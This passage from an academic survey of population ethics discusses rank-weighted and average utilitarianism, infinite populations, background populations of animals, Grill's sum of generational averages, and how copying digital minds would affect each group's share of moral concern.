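Tarsney and Thomas test the rule in a world that already contains N people at welfare 100. They first compare adding two people at 99 with adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. The first addition is better by

β − β² − 900 × β^(N + 2),

which at β = 0.99 is positive if N is at least 1,135. One unit near the bottom then outweighs 900 units at the top. They next compare adding two people at 99 with adding the same two and a third person at 99.9. Leaving out the third person is better by

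0.1 × β³ − 100 × β^(N + 3),

which is positive if N is at least 688, even though the third person would have an excellent life and harm nobody.

Results like these lead to the Snobbish Conclusion, which says that adding one life just below the best existing ones can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Suppose 2,000 people exist at welfare 100. Adding one person at 99.9 lowers the value by about 0.099. Adding any number of people at 1,000 would then raise it by less than 0.0002, because the ranks above 2,001 have so little combined weight.

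Tarsney and Thomas write that this "seems crazy to us". They could understand a theory on which adding people is always bad, or one on which a good life can do harm by lowering the average or increasing inequality. But under the rank rule, adding the person at 99.9 would be good if nobody else were as well off, and is bad only because so many people are slightly better off.

Spears and Budolfson find a related problem. Adding barely good lives can be better than adding excellent ones if enough other people exist. If 10,000 people have welfare 100, adding one person at 0.1 lowers the value by 99, while adding a hundred people at 90 lowers it by 628.

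Asheim and Zuber defended rank-discounting in 2018, before Tarsney and Thomas published their objection, but they had already accepted the features of the rule that give rise to it. They give up the requirement that copying whole populations never change their ranking, and they accept that we must take account of people whom a choice does not affect. They also admit as a drawback that a slight gain for one badly off person can outweigh large losses for many others. In return, the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the Very Sadistic Conclusion and a reversed repugnant conclusion, in which one person with a slightly better life is better than any number of people with excellent lives. They prove that, in a broad family of rank-weighted rules, only those whose weights have a finite sum can avoid all three.

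Given this result, defenders have few ways to modify the rule. Suppose they guarantee everyone a weight of at least 0.01. Tarsney and Thomas show that a rule with such a minimum approaches total utilitarianism when many other people exist, so it no longer implies the Snobbish Conclusion. But total concern then has no limit, and the Repugnant Conclusion returns. If the weights instead have a finite sum, the total weight of all ranks above N approaches zero as N grows. Some version of the Snobbish Conclusion therefore follows whenever enough people are already very well off, whatever the exact formula.

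### Equal shares among infinitely many people

Suppose now that infinitely many people exist, and that we number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. They cannot have equal shares of a fixed positive total:

- If each share is zero, the shares add up to zero.
- If each share is some w above zero, the first n people have n × w between them, which exceeds any fixed total once n is large enough.

We might instead average welfare over larger and larger regions and use the limit that the average approaches. Tarsney and Thomas consider this a natural way to define average welfare in an infinite world, if the limit exists and is the same from every starting point. But this average isn't a sum of weighted individual welfare, and changing the welfare of a finite group doesn't affect it. If everyone in an infinite world has welfare 10, raising a billion people to 20 leaves the average at 10.

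For choices that affect only finitely many people, Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an average utilitarian should switch to critical-level utilitarianism, with the average welfare of everyone else as the critical level. Helping the billion people then counts as a large improvement. But the switch gives each affected person a constant weight, so the agent no longer divides a fixed total of concern.

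Rank weights treat people impartially even in an infinite population, but they can leave infinitely many people with no weight. If infinitely many people live at welfare 1 and infinitely many at 10, the people at 1 take up ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves no rank for the people at 10. Raising everyone at 10 to 1,000 would then make no difference. And if people's welfare levels are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, nobody is the worst off, so nobody can have rank 1.

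### Shares by time, distance and simplicity

Another way to keep the total finite is to let a person's share depend on where or when they live. Economists commonly discount by time, giving the generation alive t years from now a weight of δ^t, with δ slightly below 1. At δ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, and the generation alive in a thousand years has a weight of 0.00004. If welfare can range from 0 to 10, raising every generation after year 1,000 from 0 to 10 adds only about 0.043 to the weighted sum, which is less than raising the present generation's welfare by 0.05 would add.

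The online essay *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* explains that discounting future welfare creates what economists call a dictatorship of the present. If welfare has upper and lower limits and one future is better than another, then no change to either future after a certain date could reverse the ranking. The essay still considers discounting fairly reasonable, citing a theorem that it is the only continuous rule that meets a few conditions, such as evaluating the near and the distant future separately. One proposed repair adds a term for the infinitely distant future, so that an improvement that lasts forever matters however late it begins. The extra term does not add to the value of an improvement that eventually ends.

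Time discounting gives people less weight just for being born later, which Sidgwick rejected. Asheim and Zuber's rank weights also give later people less weight if each generation is better off than the one before. But if climate change makes a later generation worse off than the present one, rank weights give the later generation more weight than the present one, while time discounting still gives it less.

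An agent could also discount by distance, though the weights would have to fall quickly. If the density of people is the same everywhere, the number living at about distance d grows in proportion to d². Weights proportional to 1/d² would therefore give the same total to every shell around the agent, and the sum over infinitely many shells would exceed any limit. Weights proportional to 1/d⁴ would keep the total finite. But as a reader of the essay remarked, the starting point is arbitrary. Two equally altruistic agents on different planets would each give the most weight to their own neighbours, and might disagree about the same choice for that reason alone.

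Weighting people by the simplicity of their location avoids singling out the agent's own time or place. Each description of a location is a string of zeros and ones, in a code where no complete description is the beginning of another. If the shortest description of a person's location has L digits, that person gets a weight of 1/2^L. This is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses, written as 0 for heads and 1 for tails, begins with that description. The series can't begin with two different descriptions, so the weights add up to at most 1.

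This comes closer to equal shares than discounting does, because most people in a large region need descriptions of similar length. Among 2^40 people, or about a trillion, at most one in 1,024 can have a description of 30 digits or fewer. But a person whose position is easy to describe can count for far more than the people nearby. If person number one trillion needs only 20 digits, because the number is round, and a neighbour needs 40, the neighbour counts about a millionth as much. The lengths also depend on the code, and a code that needs ten more digits for someone divides their weight by 1,024. Neither the roundness of a person's number nor the choice of code seems relevant to how much their suffering matters.

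### The theorems of Diamond, Basu and Mitra

Weights by time, distance and simplicity violate finite anonymity, a weak form of impartiality which requires that rearranging the welfare of finitely many people leave an outcome's value unchanged. If two people have different weights and different welfare levels, swapping their welfare levels changes the weighted sum. According to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), the economist Peter Diamond, following Frank Ramsey, introduced anonymity for infinite sequences in 1965 to express the equal treatment of present and future generations.

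Both theorems concern anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, which counts an outcome as better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Diamond showed that no continuous function assigning a real number to each infinite sequence of welfare levels between 0 and 1 satisfies both principles. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function, continuous or not, satisfies both if welfare can take at least two different values. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) states both results precisely.

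The proof needs only two welfare levels, 0 and 1. Number the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number s between 0 and 1, let x(s) be the sequence in which person n has welfare 1 if q_n is below s, and 0 otherwise. Let y(s) be the same sequence with one person's welfare raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y(s) has a higher value than x(s).

Now let t be a larger real number. Infinitely many people have 1 in x(t) and 0 in x(s). After at most one swap of two people's welfare in y(s), everyone is at least as well off in x(t) as in y(s), and some are better off, so x(t) has a higher value than y(s). So each real number s has its own interval, from the value of x(s) to the value of y(s), and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

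The theorem rules out any impartial numerical score that satisfies strong Pareto, whether or not it uses weights, but it does not rule out rankings without numbers. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes one that extends total utilitarianism. It ranks one sequence at least as high as another if, from some date on, all its generations are at least as well off and its total before that date is at least as high. This ranking gives everyone the same constant weight and satisfies both impartiality and strong Pareto, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

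Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, weaken the Pareto principle so that it applies only when nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain. An impartial numerical score that satisfies this weaker principle exists if the possible welfare levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not if they include all the negative and positive whole numbers, or every value between 0 and 1. In general, such a score exists unless the set of possible levels contains levels ordered like the negative and positive whole numbers, with no lowest and no highest.

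For the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, their score works much like leximin. It first compares how many people are at level 1, then how many are at level 2, and so on, with fewer being better. It stops at the first level that infinitely many people share. A world where everyone has welfare 1 is therefore exactly as good as one where every second person has welfare 10 and the rest have 1.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete impartial rankings satisfying even the strong Pareto principle still exist if welfare can take every value between 0 and 1. But Dubey and Laguzzi show that all such rankings are non-constructive, meaning that mathematicians can prove they exist but nobody can write one down.

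## Who is counted when the total is divided

An agent who divides a fixed total equally must decide which beings get a share. So far every person who ever lives has had one, but the agent could include only people alive now, or add animals and beings on other planets. Including more beings the choice doesn't affect can change which option is better under a fixed total, but never under constant weight.

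### The Egyptology objection

If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether someone should have a child now depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were, which seems irrelevant. McMahan raised this objection in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981). Parfit later used ancient Egyptians as the example, and philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection.

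Hudson's hermit case raised the same problem for rules intermediate between total and average utilitarianism. Under average utilitarianism, if everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 7, having a child at 8 makes the outcome better. If historians then found that ancient people had been much happier and raised their estimate of the average to 9, having the same child would make the outcome worse.

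Other people's welfare can sometimes matter to a decision about whether to have a child. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, mention a child with a slightly good life who would be much worse off than the rest of its community. Someone who cares about equality between people who trade with each other or share a government might count this against the birth. A child born now has no such relationship with the ancient Egyptians, so one can find the objection convincing without accepting separability in full. Tarsney and colleagues also extend the objection beyond the dead, finding it just as implausible that the decision should depend on the welfare of fish, or of aliens too far away to exchange messages with us in a human lifetime.

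An averager might therefore count fewer people. This would also be more practical, since nobody can find out the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. McMahan considers averaging over everyone we have reliable information about, or over only the living people in that group. Suppose we know that 10,000 living people and a million people who died recently all have a lifetime welfare of 1. We can add either 100,000 people at welfare 5 or 1,000 people at welfare 50.

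| Who shares the total with the newcomers | Average after adding 100,000 people at 5 | Average after adding 1,000 people at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 living people | 4.64 | 5.45 |
| The living and the million dead | 1.36 | 1.05 |

Counting only the living favours creating the smaller group, but counting the dead as well favours the larger one. If we use all the information we have, finding the records of the dead should change our minds about whom to create. McMahan allows that an averager might treat the shorter lists as approximations to the average of everyone who ever lives. But leaving out most of those people can easily give the wrong ranking, as the example shows.

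Whom we count also affects population policy. Suppose 100 billion past people each had welfare 1, and the future could contain either 100 billion people at 10 or 200 billion at 9.5. The smaller future has the higher average if we count only future people, but the larger one does if we count everyone in history, at about 6.67 against 5.5. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, expect future people to be better off than past people, given the long decline in mortality and poverty. If they are right, someone who includes past people in the average may favour a larger future population even if its members would each be slightly worse off.

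### Averaging beside a large background population

The background population consists of everyone who will exist at the same welfare levels whichever option we choose. Suppose it contains b beings with an average welfare of c. Suppose also that an option leads to n other people, whose welfare adds up to S. The average over everyone is then

(b × c + S) / (b + n) = c + (S − n × c) / (b + n).

On the right, S − n × c is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives to the n people if the critical level is c. Two options with different numbers of people have different denominators, but if b is far larger than either number, the denominators are almost equal, and the option with the higher critical-level value also has the higher average.

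Tarsney and Thomas prove this as a theorem and calculate how large the background must be. If the better option by the critical-level sum has n₁ people and a value of V₁, and the other has n₂ people and a value of V₂, averaging agrees with that ranking once

b > (n₁ × V₂ − n₂ × V₁) / (V₁ − V₂).

In McMahan's example, c is 1, so the larger group has a value of 400,000 and the smaller group 49,000. Averaging favours the larger group if there are at least 12,821 background people. The 10,000 living people are too few, but counting the dead as well gives more than enough.

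The theorem holds even though averaging fixes total concern and a critical-level rule doesn't. Under averaging, each person's weight is 1/(b + n), which hardly changes with n if b is very large. The fixed total covers everyone on the list, while total concern for the people affected by the choice is n/(b + n), which then grows almost in proportion to their number. The growth exponent for this group is b/(b + n), which is 0 if there is no background and approaches 1 as the background grows. If the background average is zero, the affected people's contribution also has the same form as the bounded rule kN/(k + N), with real beings in place of the k imaginary ones.

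Suppose 10^10 people have welfare 1 (an example adapted from Tarsney and Thomas). We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and add 10^12 people at 1.5.

| Background population | Average if we raise everyone to 2 | Average if we add 10^12 people at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.495 |
| 10^18 beings at welfare 0 | 2 × 10^−8 | 1.5 × 10^−6 |

Without a background, averaging favours helping the existing people, however many new people we could add. With 10^18 background beings at welfare 0, it favours adding the new people, which makes the average about 75 times as high as helping the existing people would. A background of about 3.4 billion beings at welfare 0, fewer than the ten billion people in the example, would be enough to reverse the ranking.

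The average welfare of the background population matters as well as its size. If the 10^18 beings had an average welfare of 1.6, each of the trillion newcomers at 1.5 would count as a small loss, so adding them would be worse than doing nothing.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that the variable-value views of Hurka and Ng approach the same critical-level rule. Rules that penalise inequality approach a different kind of separable rule, one that transforms each person's welfare before adding it up. Suppose a rule subtracts from total welfare a quarter of the average gap between two people, multiplied by the population. If nearly everyone in the background has welfare 0, an extra person at 10 adds about 5 and an extra person at −10 subtracts about 15, because both increase inequality. An aversion to inequality then works like extra concern for people with bad lives. (Asheim and Zuber's rank weights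 are an exception, since they approach absolute priority for the worst off.)

### How many others are there?

Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are very large, mainly because of animals. To estimate the total number of animals, they multiply the number alive at any time by the share that die each year and by the number of years.

| Animals counted | Alive at any time | Share dying each year | Years | Total |
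|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals since the dinosaurs died out | 10^11 | 0.1 | 66 million | 6.6 × 10^17 |
| All vertebrates | 10^13 | 0.1 | 500 million | 5 × 10^20 |

Only about 10^11 humans have ever lived, and fewer than 10^10 are alive today. Tarsney and Thomas intend their animal figures to be low. They use an annual death rate of 0.1, which implies a life expectancy of ten years, but many wild animals die soon after birth. Wild populations were also probably larger before humans took over so much of their habitat. The estimate assumes that populations stayed at roughly their present level for tens of millions of years, which nobody can check closely. But even if it were 66 million times too high, there would still have been ten billion past mammals. The assumption that each of these animals has welfare and gets a full share matters more.

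The future could be large too. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^17 people in total, slightly fewer than the number of past mammals. If humanity settled other galaxies, the future could contain far more people than Earth has had animals. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach. So if civilisations are common, more than 99% of them are part of the background. This is speculative, since we have no evidence of any civilisation but our own.

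The background population's average welfare is harder to estimate. If the population consists mostly of small animals with short lives, the average is probably close to zero, and Tarsney and Thomas think it could well be negative. If it is slightly negative, averaging would work much like total utilitarianism with a critical level slightly below zero, so adding people with very slightly bad lives would count as an improvement. If most background beings belong to advanced alien civilisations, their average welfare could be almost anything.

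This removes much of averaging's practical advantage. Its rankings still don't depend on where we put the zero, because moving the zero moves the background average by the same amount. But to tell whether a new life makes things better, an averager must now know how human welfare compares with the average welfare of mice, fish and perhaps aliens. That seems at least as hard as finding the level at which a human life is neither good nor bad.

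Including animals also changes the Egyptology objection. Discovering another 200 million Egyptians at welfare 10 would raise the average of 6.6 × 10^17 mammals by about 3 × 10^−9, which could hardly affect anyone's decision to have a child. A discovery about how prehistoric rodents felt could affect that decision much more, which is no improvement for someone who thought the Egyptians were irrelevant to it.

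### Counting only the future one can affect

An averager could try to leave out most of the background by counting only beings in the agent's causal future, the region of space and time that the agent's actions could influence. This rule excludes the Stone Age, ancient Egypt and distant galaxies for the same reason, so it is less arbitrary than a list based on what we happen to know.

Tarsney and Thomas object that the restriction abandons the idea of making the world better. An action could raise the average in the agent's own future while lowering the average for the world as a whole, and it is hard to explain why the first effect should count in its favour. An averager might answer that we are responsible only for what we can affect. But a total utilitarian can agree without changing any ranking, because unaffected people add the same amount to every total.

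The restriction also brings agents with the same values into conflict. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, Ann and Ben each want the highest average welfare in their own causal future. Ann chooses first. She can create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later. Ben can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. Nobody else exists.

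| Ann creates | Ben creates | Average for Ann | Average for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early person at 0 | Three people at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| The early person at 0 | One person at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| The later person at −1 | Three people at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The later person at −1 | One person at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person, who is already dead, and creates the one person at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to count that person and creates the three people at 5, which gives Ann 3.5. Ann therefore creates someone with a bad life to influence Ben's choice. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

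If both averaged over everyone, Ben would create the three people after Ann created the person at 0, because 3.75 is higher than 3. The conflict arises because people stop being counted as time passes. An earlier agent therefore has a reason to delay important events, even if the delay has drawbacks, so that later agents will have to count them. A single person could have the same conflict with their later self but might avoid it by making a plan and sticking to it, which is harder for separate agents.

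Even the causal future contains a large background population. By the same method, at least 10^12 wild mammals and 10^14 vertebrates will die over the next hundred years. Our choices may affect which animals are born, but most choices will hardly change how many there are at each welfare level, which is all that matters here. Tarsney and Thomas compare spending a million dollars on bed nets against malaria with spending it on reducing risks to humanity's survival. Either way, the distribution of welfare among most people over the next few decades would be much the same. Restricting the average to the causal future therefore excludes the ancient Egyptians, but in ordinary choices averaging still behaves much like a critical-level rule.

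### Counting a mouse as a fraction of a person

Another response still counts animals but gives them smaller shares than people. Having a smaller share is different from having less welfare. If a mouse has welfare close to zero but gets a full share, it pulls the average towards zero as much as a person at that level would. Counting the mouse as a fiftieth of a person also reduces its share to a fiftieth of a person's.

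The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of 1/50 for mice. If mice are typical of past mammals, this reduces the background from 6.6 × 10^17 to about 1.3 × 10^16. Humans have about 2,875 times as many neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as mice. Using that ratio instead, Tarsney and Thomas reduce the background to about 2.3 × 10^14. If shares are also proportional to lifespan, with ten years for a mouse and a hundred for a person, the background falls to about 2.3 × 10^13, which is still more than two thousand times the present human population.

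The table gives the growth exponent b/(b + n) that results from these numbers, first for a choice that affects the ten billion people alive now and then for one that affects 10^17 future people.

| Background counted | Growth exponent for 10^10 people | Growth exponent for 10^17 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 10^11 past humans | 0.91 | 0.000001 |
| Mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 0.9996 | 0.0002 |
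| Mammals, each counted as one | almost 1 | 0.87 |
| Vertebrates, each counted as one | almost 1 | 0.9998 |

Counting animals fractionally makes almost no difference to choices about the present population. Even an averager who excludes animals gives each present person nearly the same weight however many there are, because about ten times as many humans have already died. But the way we count animals matters a great deal for choices about the very long future. If each mammal has a full share, total concern for future people grows almost in proportion to their number. If shares depend on neurons and lifespan, total concern has almost stopped growing by the time there are 10^17 future people.

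Fractional counting can therefore preserve much of the difference between averaging and total utilitarianism, but only in choices about enormous populations and only by giving up equal weights. Tarsney and Thomas object that unequal shares seem to conflict with impartiality. Someone who thinks a mouse's pain matters less than a person's equally bad pain will not mind this. But an averager would need a reason for the particular fraction that is independent of making the background population small enough, and a neuron count doesn't obviously provide one.

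### Repugnant additions

Averaging avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare two complete worlds, but it can give almost the same answer as constant weight when we compare additions to a large existing population. Suppose that ten million people already exist at welfare 0, and that we can add either world A, with its 1,000 people at welfare 10, or a larger population at welfare 0.01. Adding world A raises the average from 0 to about 0.001. Adding 1.12 million people at 0.01 raises it slightly more. Under constant weight, the larger group would need just over a million people to be the better addition.

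Spears and Budolfson argue that cases like this are just as repugnant as Parfit's. The usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion covers only cases in which nobody else exists. They widen it to cases in which we add either the excellent lives or the barely good ones to a group that exists whichever we add. They define a "very repugnant conclusion" in the same way, except that any number of terrible lives come with the barely good ones. In the example above, adding ten million people at 0.01 together with a thousand at −10 raises the average to about 0.0045, so averaging ranks this addition above world A as well.

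They prove that a large class of rules has both implications, including total, average and variable-value utilitarianism and many versions of these that give extra weight to the badly off. The main assumption is that any fixed group becomes negligible among enough people at the same welfare level. If an enormous population already exists at a level just above zero, adding the excellent lives hardly changes the overall level, because there are so few of them. Adding a far larger number of people at a slightly higher level raises the overall level close to theirs, even if some terrible lives come with them.

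Some of these cases are problems for averaging but not for total utilitarianism. Suppose ten people exist at welfare −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the excellent lives gives a total of −10 and an average of −0.5. Adding the barely good lives gives a total of about −100 but an average of about −0.01. Averaging favours the barely good lives because dividing the total among so many more people brings the average closer to zero. Budolfson and Spears note that averaging would still favour adding the 10,000 lives if they were exactly neutral.

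A rule with a positive critical level falls outside the widened definition, since it is separable and counts adding barely good lives as a loss whoever else exists. To cover it, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again, so that the tiny benefits can go to people who exist anyway. Suppose that creating a thousand people at −10 instead of a thousand at 10 would give three million other people an extra 0.01 each. The loss of 20,000 is smaller than the gain of 30,000, so every equal-weight rule of the kinds discussed here favours creating the miserable people. Rank weights can have a similar result if the people who gain are the worst off.

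Spears and Budolfson conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion can't help us choose between rules, because every rule that population economists defend implies some version of it. They don't say which rule we should adopt. The published version of their paper, *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), keeps the claim that any plausible rule is affected.

This argument depends on treating the existing population as irrelevant to whether a choice is repugnant, which an averager can deny. If we add world A to ten million people at welfare 0, almost everybody in the resulting world still has a neutral life, so an averager who rejects this addition isn't rejecting a world in which everyone flourishes. Someone who accepts separability will say that the ten million make no difference to the comparison, but averagers already reject separability. They can consistently find Parfit's comparison of complete worlds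 repugnant and the comparison of additions much less so.

McMahan made a related reply to R. I. Sikora, who had earlier tried to show that other theories share the problem. Sikora imagined the sterile and barely happy survivors of a nuclear war, who could repopulate the world with happy children, but only by making some sacrifice themselves. He said that any theory that didn't require them to do so implied the Repugnant Conclusion. McMahan answered that the world without the children has neither the larger population nor the greater total. He argued that people object to the claim that a huge population of poor lives is better than a world in which everyone is better off.

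The same reply works well against the last of Spears and Budolfson's definitions. The three million people who gain 0.01 exist under both options, and the total number of people is the same. We may well find the result disturbing, but it concerns how a theory adds up tiny benefits, not whether extra people can make up for lower welfare. All rules have some repugnant implication, but that doesn't make them equally bad. One rule might have it in every situation and another only beside an unusual background.

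Averaging can't make much use of this last point if the estimates of past animals are roughly right. Take Parfit's ten billion excellent lives at welfare 100, and ask how many people at 0.01 would be a better addition to the world. Under constant weight, the answer is anything over 100 trillion. Under averaging with 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals at welfare 0, it is anything over about 100.015 trillion. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Repugnant Addition and find it nearly as hard to accept as the original conclusion. (Geometric rank weights escape their version, which must hold for every group of excellent lives, even a group of one.)

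If the background average is somewhat above 0.01, no number of people at 0.01 would be a better addition than the ten billion, since each of them would lower the average. But averaging then has the opposite problem, because if the background population is large enough and its average welfare is positive, adding enough people with good but below-average lives is worse than adding any given population in torment. Averaging has both of these implications, whereas a critical-level rule has only one, depending on where its critical level is. Which implication of averaging applies in our world depends on how well off the universe's other inhabitants have been.

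## Separate totals for generations and groups

An agent can divide people into groups and give each group its own fixed total of concern, instead of deciding who shares in a single total. If each total is 1 and a group's members share it equally, the value of an outcome is the sum of the groups' average welfare. A group gets no more concern when it doubles in size, but each new group adds another total. Tarsney and colleagues point out that this approach is equivalent to average utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group, and to total utilitarianism if each person is a separate group.

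### Grill's sum of averages

Grill puts everyone born in the same year into one group. His formula is

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T,

where a_t is the average lifetime welfare of the people born in year t. Someone born in a year with m births has a weight of 1/m.

This answers the Egyptology objection in its original form, because the welfare of the ancient dead no longer affects whether a birth this year makes things better. It also gives value to a longer human future. Suppose 100 people are born every year, all with welfare 10. The single average is 10 whether this goes on for 1,000 years or 2,000, but the sum of averages is 10,000 in the first case and 20,000 in the second. In Hurka's example, future lives would contain only 90,000 units of happiness, so a single average favours letting humanity die out. Grill's rule instead counts each further year of births as a gain of 90,000. Grill thinks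 this fits what most of us hope for, since we want humanity to last but don't particularly want many people to be born in 2100.

He uses the year of birth because the alternatives can reward early deaths. Suppose we counted each life in every year it lasted. One person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90, and another could live to 80 with a welfare of 50 or die at 70 with a welfare of 48. If the second person lives to 80, there are 80 years with an average of 70, for a total of 5,600. If they die at 70, there are 70 years with an average of 69 and ten with an average of 90, for a total of 5,730, so the early death would count as an improvement. Assigning lives to their year of death can have the same result. A person's year of birth doesn't depend on how long they live, so an early death can affect the score only by changing that person's lifetime welfare.

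A year without births would score nothing even if many happy people were alive. Grill therefore suggests a moving average, in which each year's score is the average welfare of everyone born within 15 years of it. If 40 years passed without births, only ten of them would then score nothing.

Valuing a longer future brings back two problems that a single average avoids. First, the ranking of futures depends on where we set the zero of the welfare scale. A thousand years at welfare 10 score 10,000, and 2,000 years at welfare 6 score 12,000. If we had set the zero three units too low, the corrected scores would be 7,000 and 6,000, reversing the ranking. Second, valuing length leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, as Hurka pointed out in 1982. On a scale where 1 is barely good and 1,000 is superb, five million years at 1,000 are no better than five billion years at 1.

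Grill accepts this result and denies that it is repugnant, partly because he finds it more intuitive to value the length of humanity's future than the number of people. For those who disagree, he offers a modification that gives extra value to high yearly averages. He is less keen on giving later generations lower value than earlier ones, since he sees no reason why one more generation should matter less just because many have already lived.

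Grill's rule still gives no weight to the number of people born each year, so it ranks one birth a year at welfare 10.1 above a billion births a year at 10. Grill suggests that the first million good lives in each year might add some separate value. He also restricts the rule to future people with good lives, which excludes cases where adding miserable lives raises an average.

### Making everyone worse off

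Suppose the first generation contains two people, with welfare 10 and 2, and the second contains one person with welfare 2. We could delay the birth of the worse-off person in the first generation so that they belong to the second, but this would lower everyone's welfare by 1.

| | First generation | Second generation | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the delay | 10 and 2 (average 6) | 2 (average 2) | 8 |
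| With the delay | 9 (average 9) | 1 and 1 (average 1) | 10 |

The same three people exist either way, and the delay makes each of them worse off. Total welfare falls from 14 to 11 and average welfare from about 4.7 to 3.7, yet the sum of averages rises. The best-off person no longer shares a total with anyone, so their weight goes from 1/2 to 1 and their contribution from 5 to 9. The other two now share one total, and their combined contribution falls from 3 to 1.

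Tarsney and colleagues consider this kind of case decisive against Grill's rule. In their own example, the averages of both generations rise even though everyone loses. Two people with welfare of 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one person with welfare of 11 is born in the second. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses 1, the averages go from 26 and 11 to 30 and 15. (Statisticians call this the Okie paradox, after Will Rogers's joke that the Okies who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.) Tarsney and colleagues credit Toby Ord with raising the objection earlier in an unpublished paper, and Broome with raising a similar objection.

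Even if nobody could have been born a generation later than they were, so that the delay replaces one person with another, the rule would still favour making everybody else worse off in order to have a child with a worse life. The moving average reduces how much everyone can lose, but the rule still favours some outcomes in which everyone loses. Suppose the two generations are born 31 years apart, we delay the one birth by only a year, and everyone loses 0.05. The score rises from 248 to 248.9.

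Grill could answer that future lives matter only collectively, through how well each generation does. He does say it is better for all generations to do well than for some to do well and others badly, even if the same lives are lived. That view can't justify the delay in the table, which moves the two averages further apart. It also fits poorly with his reason for using the year of birth, which was to stop a population's value from rising when a person's life gets worse. Tarsney and colleagues add that the people born in a given year have no interests as a group. A club or a corporation, by contrast, might have something like goals of its own.

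They also doubt that averaging correctly expresses Grill's idea that adding one more ordinary future life has no value. Under his rule, adding a life has no value only if that life is exactly average for its generation.

Being born at the same time is also a weak reason for two lives to affect each other's value. If the groups include animals, a couple who expect their child to be well off might have reason to avoid a year when periodical cicadas hatch, because the child would raise the average more in a smaller cohort. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can also disagree about whether beings on distant planets were born in the same year, so the ranking could depend on the observer's speed.

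Tarsney and colleagues extend their main objection to every rule that adds up group averages and falls between averaging and total utilitarianism, as long as people can belong to different groups in different outcomes. The objection would not apply to a rule whose groups have fixed members.

### When one group can copy itself

A separate total also stops a group from gaining concern by adding members. This matters little among humans, who reproduce slowly, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers computer programs with experiences and interests of their own. Given enough hardware, a population of such minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

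Suppose that 100 humans share the world with 100 digital minds, which then copy themselves until there are 9,900.

| | Humans' share of concern before copying | Humans' share after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | 50% | 1% |
| A single fixed total | 50% | 1% |
| A separate fixed total for each group | 50% | 50% |

The first two rules agree because they weight everyone equally, so the weight cancels out when we calculate a group's share. This is true of every equal-weight rule, whatever the growth exponent. The 100 humans keep a total weight of 100 under constant weight, and their combined weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01 under a single fixed total of 1, but only their share matters in conflicts with the digital minds. Suppose a policy gives each human 10 units of welfare and takes 1 unit from each digital mind. Under constant weight, it produces a net gain of 900 before the copying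 and a net loss of 8,900 afterwards. Under the single fixed total, it also goes from a net gain to a net loss. With separate totals, it produces a net gain of 9 both before and after the copying.

Nobody knows whether computer programs will have welfare, but there may soon be many candidates. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He defines them by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. One expert quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025) expects early systems with experiences to be so numerous that their combined capacity for welfare would be comparable with humanity's within a year or two.

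Shiller also points out that such minds are hard to count, since a single model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. A billion virtual friends alongside eight billion humans would make up 11% of the population. If every hundred of them were one mind, they would make up about 0.1%. Separate totals avoid this problem as long as the friends have similar welfare, because their average is the same however we count them.

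Shulman and Bostrom discuss what copying would do to institutions that treat everyone equally. If digital minds were entitled to a universal basic income, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that copies itself might have to share its voting power with the copies. If each of the original digital minds made 98 copies, each group of 99 would share one vote, and humans would keep half of all votes. They point out that we would probably want a similar rule for humans who could duplicate themselves.

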